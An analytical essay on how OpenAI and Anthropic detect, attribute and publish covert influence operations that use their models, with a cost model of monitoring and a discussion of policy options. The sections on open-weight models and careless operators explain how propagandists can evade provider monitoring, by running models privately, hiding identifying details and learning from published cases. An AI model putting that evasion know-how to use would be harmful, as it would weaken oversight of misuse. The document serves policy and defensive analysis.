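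In one report, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima while posing as the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet did report such an event. After the story reached Poland, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI therefore rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given, but one politician's reaction is weak evidence that the operation changed anything.

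The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", placed almost 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under seven false names. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI thought a commercial firm was probably running the campaign for a client but could not identify the firm or the client.

Other Iranian users revealed their employers in their conversations with Claude. The three who planned propaganda campaigns had hidden their locations with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs, according to Anthropic. Anthropic linked each account to a state body using these statements, the official branding on the users' documents and public information about them.

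Earlier cases suggested that information about sponsors and intentions comes mostly from insiders and leaked files. A company that hosts an AI model can learn this from users' requests, without a leak. For example, a user linked to Rybar, the Russian media organization, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. In related plans, the most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

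### From detection to publication

An investigation usually starts when a company's own systems or staff detect suspicious activity. The case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-written social media posts. Users in Russia had told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues to their nationality. Their posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel.

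OpenAI's investigators then traced 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website to other publications. The site had credited some of these articles to the wrong authors. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. Investigators found the articles through posts that ChatGPT had written, although it had not written the articles themselves.

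The company bans the accounts once it is confident enough. It may also share technical indicators, such as account names and web addresses, with platforms, other AI companies or authorities to help them find the rest of the network. Banned operators often come back. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to return and built detection around his habits. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in 2024, and its *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how the operation returned.

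A case can take months to become public. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company had disrupted as early as December 2025. Once a case is public, reporters can check it. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the Burke Institute's supposed authors, who hadn't known the site was using her name, and found that some of the institute's listed experts had died before it was founded. The institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank.

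Some cases begin with a tip. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic's investigation uncovered the Kenyan operation. Reporters and activists can also find what a company has missed. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2026) obtained invoices for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, each costing a little over €20 a month. The email addresses on them led to Artur Tevosyan, who coordinated influence work in the Central African Republic for Politology, a network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's organizations. OpenAI suspended a group of accounts it had connected to the invoices. Anthropic confirmed it had received the information and was investigating.

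Tevosyan's invoices show why a company can miss an operation in its own data. The accounts were mostly used to translate and summarize press reviews and to do research from public sources, as many students and journalists do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. All Eyes on Wagner identified Tevosyan by his email addresses, not by anything he had asked the models to do.

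### What companies miss or leave out

An AI company sees the requests people make to its own models, but not what they do with other companies' tools. "Stop News", for example, made videos with other companies' AI tools. In the Burke Institute case, a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not work out how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

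Yet a company can sometimes make connections that nobody else could. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said the company had linked a set of tweets to articles in Latin American newspapers, and could not have done so without seeing how the operators used AI.

The operators may also be lying to their own bosses. The people behind "Dark Clark" took credit for events they had no part in, so OpenAI could not assume their reports were true. They also claimed activities that others had linked to Politology, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology but did not attribute the campaign to a specific group.

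A leak about Politology itself was much more informative. An anonymous source sent the editor of The Continent, an African news outlet, 76 internal documents totaling 1,431 pages. According to Forbidden Stories, they included accounts, strategic plans and biographies of employees. A user is unlikely to paste a staff list or a full set of accounts into a chatbot, because there is little reason to.

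Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but that doesn't show how many it has found or missed. The company did not name the outlets that published the "Bogus Bylines" articles. Reporters identified some of them, including the Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors. A company may have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting a victim or hiding how it caught someone, but outsiders can't easily tell those reasons from a wish to avoid embarrassment.

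Commercial interests can affect which cases get attention. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) concerns Chinese operations that opposed American data centers, which OpenAI needs, and spread a false claim that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The report describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI rated the campaign about itself only Category One, but still wrote that it "should raise concerns". OpenAI was the campaign's target and the main source of evidence about it, and also judged how serious it was, using a scale invented by Nimmo, who leads its investigations.

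The evidence doesn't suggest that companies invent cases. OpenAI's findings about the Burke Institute held up when reporters checked them, and Anthropic linked an operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a country that American AI companies court as an investor and a customer. It is harder to rule out that companies are selective about which cases they publish.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

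Musser also estimated how much a company's monitoring adds to the cost of an operation. The estimate needs two more quantities:

- λ (lambda), the chance that any one draft gets the operator caught; and
- P, the cost of starting again after a ban.

A reviewed post written with a monitored model then costs:

(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

Musser assumes that getting a new account takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, which costs about $6.84 on average. The table applies this cost to the earlier example of 10 million reviewed posts, with three in four drafts usable and the other inputs at their midpoints. Writing the posts by hand would cost $3.65 million.

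| Chance of detection per draft | Bans during the campaign | Added cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,300 | $9,000 | $0.95 million |
| 0.1% | 13,000 | $91,000 | $1.03 million |
| 1% | 133,000 | $912,000 | $1.86 million |
| 10% | 1.3 million | $9.1 million | $10.1 million |

Across Musser's simulations, detection rates below about 0.1% per draft cost a propagandist little. At 10%, writing by hand is cheaper than using the model. The two cost the same at an average detection rate of about 4%, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 12%. In the example above, they break even at about 3%, or one ban for every 34 drafts.

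These results assume that the only alternative is to hire writers. If an open-weight model is available, a propagandist will switch to it as soon as monitoring costs more than the difference in quality. The most that monitoring can add to the cost of each published post is therefore:

(w/(αL) + IC) × (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)

Here p₁ is the share of usable drafts from the hosted model and p₂ is the share from the open-weight one. This maximum doesn't depend on P or λ, so better detection or costlier bans can't raise it.

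If the open-weight model is 90% as good, Musser finds that monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, and about $105,000 at the midpoints. Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for models that produce usable drafts 75% and 70% of the time. That looks too high, because these two models are closer in quality, so the maximum should be lower than in the first case. For this pair, the formula gives about $67,000 at the midpoints.

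Musser's P covers only the time needed to open another account. Detecting "Dark Clark" also exposed a front organization that the operators had staffed and paid for, a loss far greater than $6.84. Monitoring may therefore hurt operators more by revealing their secrets than by getting their accounts banned, at least when they put those secrets into their requests.

### The gap between hosted and open-weight models

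By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best hosted ones. For short political comments, the difference is probably negligible. If 95% of a hosted model's drafts are usable and 90% of an open-weight model's are, and computing is almost free, switching to the open-weight model adds about $36,000 to the cost of 10 million reviewed posts. A sponsor that posts drafts without reviewing them would save almost nothing by staying with the hosted model.

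The gap matters more for difficult work, such as building a voter-targeting system or imitating a particular person for weeks. A sponsor could still use a hosted model to write software that looks harmless and an open-weight model to run the campaign, in which case the hosted model's developer would see only the programming.

Convenience partly explains why people still get caught using ChatGPT, even if open-weight models are good enough and safer for the sponsor. Tevosyan needed a subscription and an email address, whereas running a large model privately takes equipment and some skill. Musser similarly argues that propagandists may settle for an easy option even when another would be cheaper. The person who writes the reports may also care more about finishing early than about the sponsor's secrecy.

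Monitoring by AI companies therefore works mainly against careless operators, who may become more careful. Each published case shows other operators what to avoid typing. Open-weight models are also becoming easier to use, and some companies host them and rent out access. Those companies could monitor their customers too, but an operator who runs the model on private equipment avoids monitoring by both the hosting companies and the model's developer.

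### Platforms, researchers and governments

An influence operation has to publish its posts, so social media platforms can compare its accounts' login times, internet addresses and connections to each other, whether a person or an open-weight model wrote the text. The Chinese police user reported that platforms had quickly removed many of the accounts attacking Takaichi, apparently without help from ChatGPT's records. But platforms usually can't see who ordered the posts, and AI can remove clues that they and researchers have relied on, such as identical wording and clumsy translation.

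Independent researchers depend heavily on data from the platforms, and some of it has become harder to get. Twitter stopped releasing the posts of fake networks to researchers after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and it began charging high prices for data the next year. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track how posts spread, in August 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request some data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

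The US government also dismantled much of its own specialist capacity in 2025:

- In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.
- The same month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave.
- In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation.
- In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

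Officials argued that such offices were wasteful or had helped to suppress Americans' lawful speech. The risk to speech is real, because a government that tells platforms about foreign accounts can also press them to remove domestic critics.

Even so, the closures removed people whose job was to pass on warnings. In 2020 the FBI tipped off Facebook about the fake news outlet for which the Internet Research Agency had hired unsuspecting freelance journalists. American agencies can still detect operations, as their officials' comments to The New York Times in September 2026 show, but they have fewer specialists to receive cases from AI companies. Outside government, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center wrote about the Burke Institute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The institute had listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, though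 none of them had heard of it.

The evidence that outsiders use can disappear too. OpenAI checked the Jie Lijian hoax against reporting by Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government. In March 2025 the government put almost all of the broadcaster's staff on leave.

### Reporting duties, customer checks and records

AI companies mostly publish these cases voluntarily. A law could instead require them to report any influence operation they have confirmed and banned. American law already requires online companies to report sexual images of children that they find, but doesn't require them to search for such images. A similar duty for influence operations would make it harder to hide an embarrassing case.

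Influence operations are harder to define than such images. A post by a false persona may look like one by a sincere citizen, and much deceptive political posting is legal. A company that must report everything it finds may also search less thoroughly. And the government receiving the report may be the operation's sponsor. The Kenyan operation praised a government minister, so a company that had to report it to the authorities in Nairobi might only be warning the operation's beneficiaries.

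A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. Companies could be required to publish regular counts of the operations they have investigated, banned and publicly described, and to let an independent auditor examine the unpublished cases. The public would then know whether 30 published cases came from 35 investigations or 3,000, and companies would not have to hand private conversations to a government.

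Customer checks would raise P by making accounts more expensive to replace. If identity verification raised the cost of a replacement account from $6.84 to $100, the detection rate needed to make human writers cheaper in the earlier example would fall from about 3% to 0.2%. But the propagandist would switch to an equally good open-weight model if one were available.

The known cases suggest that identity checks would catch some operators and miss others. One of Tevosyan's invoices carried the name of a French embassy employee whom Politology's media had attacked, and the billing address was a building in Madrid that rents apartments to tourists. A proper check might have caught both. But LKM Company and the Istanbul contractor were real businesses and could have passed. Identity checks would also exclude people with good reasons to hide, such as an Iranian dissident using a VPN. Checking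 only customers who generate very large volumes of text would spare most people, but would miss someone who only writes reports to a boss.

Some users of open-weight models run them on rented computers, so identity checks by cloud providers could reach them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. It had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. Under such a rule, providers would learn who was renting their machines, but not what those customers were writing.

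Record keeping has a similar trade-off. Investigators can connect accounts over months only if the company still has the old conversations. But stored conversations can leak, and governments and courts can demand them. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy, and the requirement lasted until September. A law requiring every AI company to keep every conversation for years would create the same problem permanently, for hundreds of millions of people who have nothing to do with propaganda. Keeping account details and the records of banned users for longer, and deleting ordinary conversations sooner, would preserve much of the records' value to investigators while better protecting privacy.

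### Governments that run their own models

None of these measures lets outsiders see what a government does with an open-weight model on its own servers. No AI company sees the requests, and the government can exempt itself from any reporting law it passes. A developer that installs its model on a government's private system may also be unable to see how it is used.

Platforms can still notice the posts, even when their own country's government is behind them. Facebook's staff easily spotted the Pentagon's anti-vaccine accounts in 2020, and the company's complaints eventually reached officials who ended the campaign. Careful use of AI agents could make such accounts harder to spot. Foreign intelligence agencies may also detect an operation, but they publish what they know only when it suits their government.

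As a check on its own agencies, a democracy could require them to keep complete logs of any AI system used for covert influence, store the logs where operators can't alter them, and open them to inspectors general and legislators with security clearances. These logs could be a better record than soldiers' memories. They would help only if the inspectors were independent, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

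In an authoritarian state, the records would belong to the officials who ordered the propaganda. If the Chinese police user had polished the status reports with DeepSeek or Qwen instead of ChatGPT, outsiders could still have found the hashtag and cartoons attacking Takaichi, but they would not have learned from those that 300 people in one province were doing this work.
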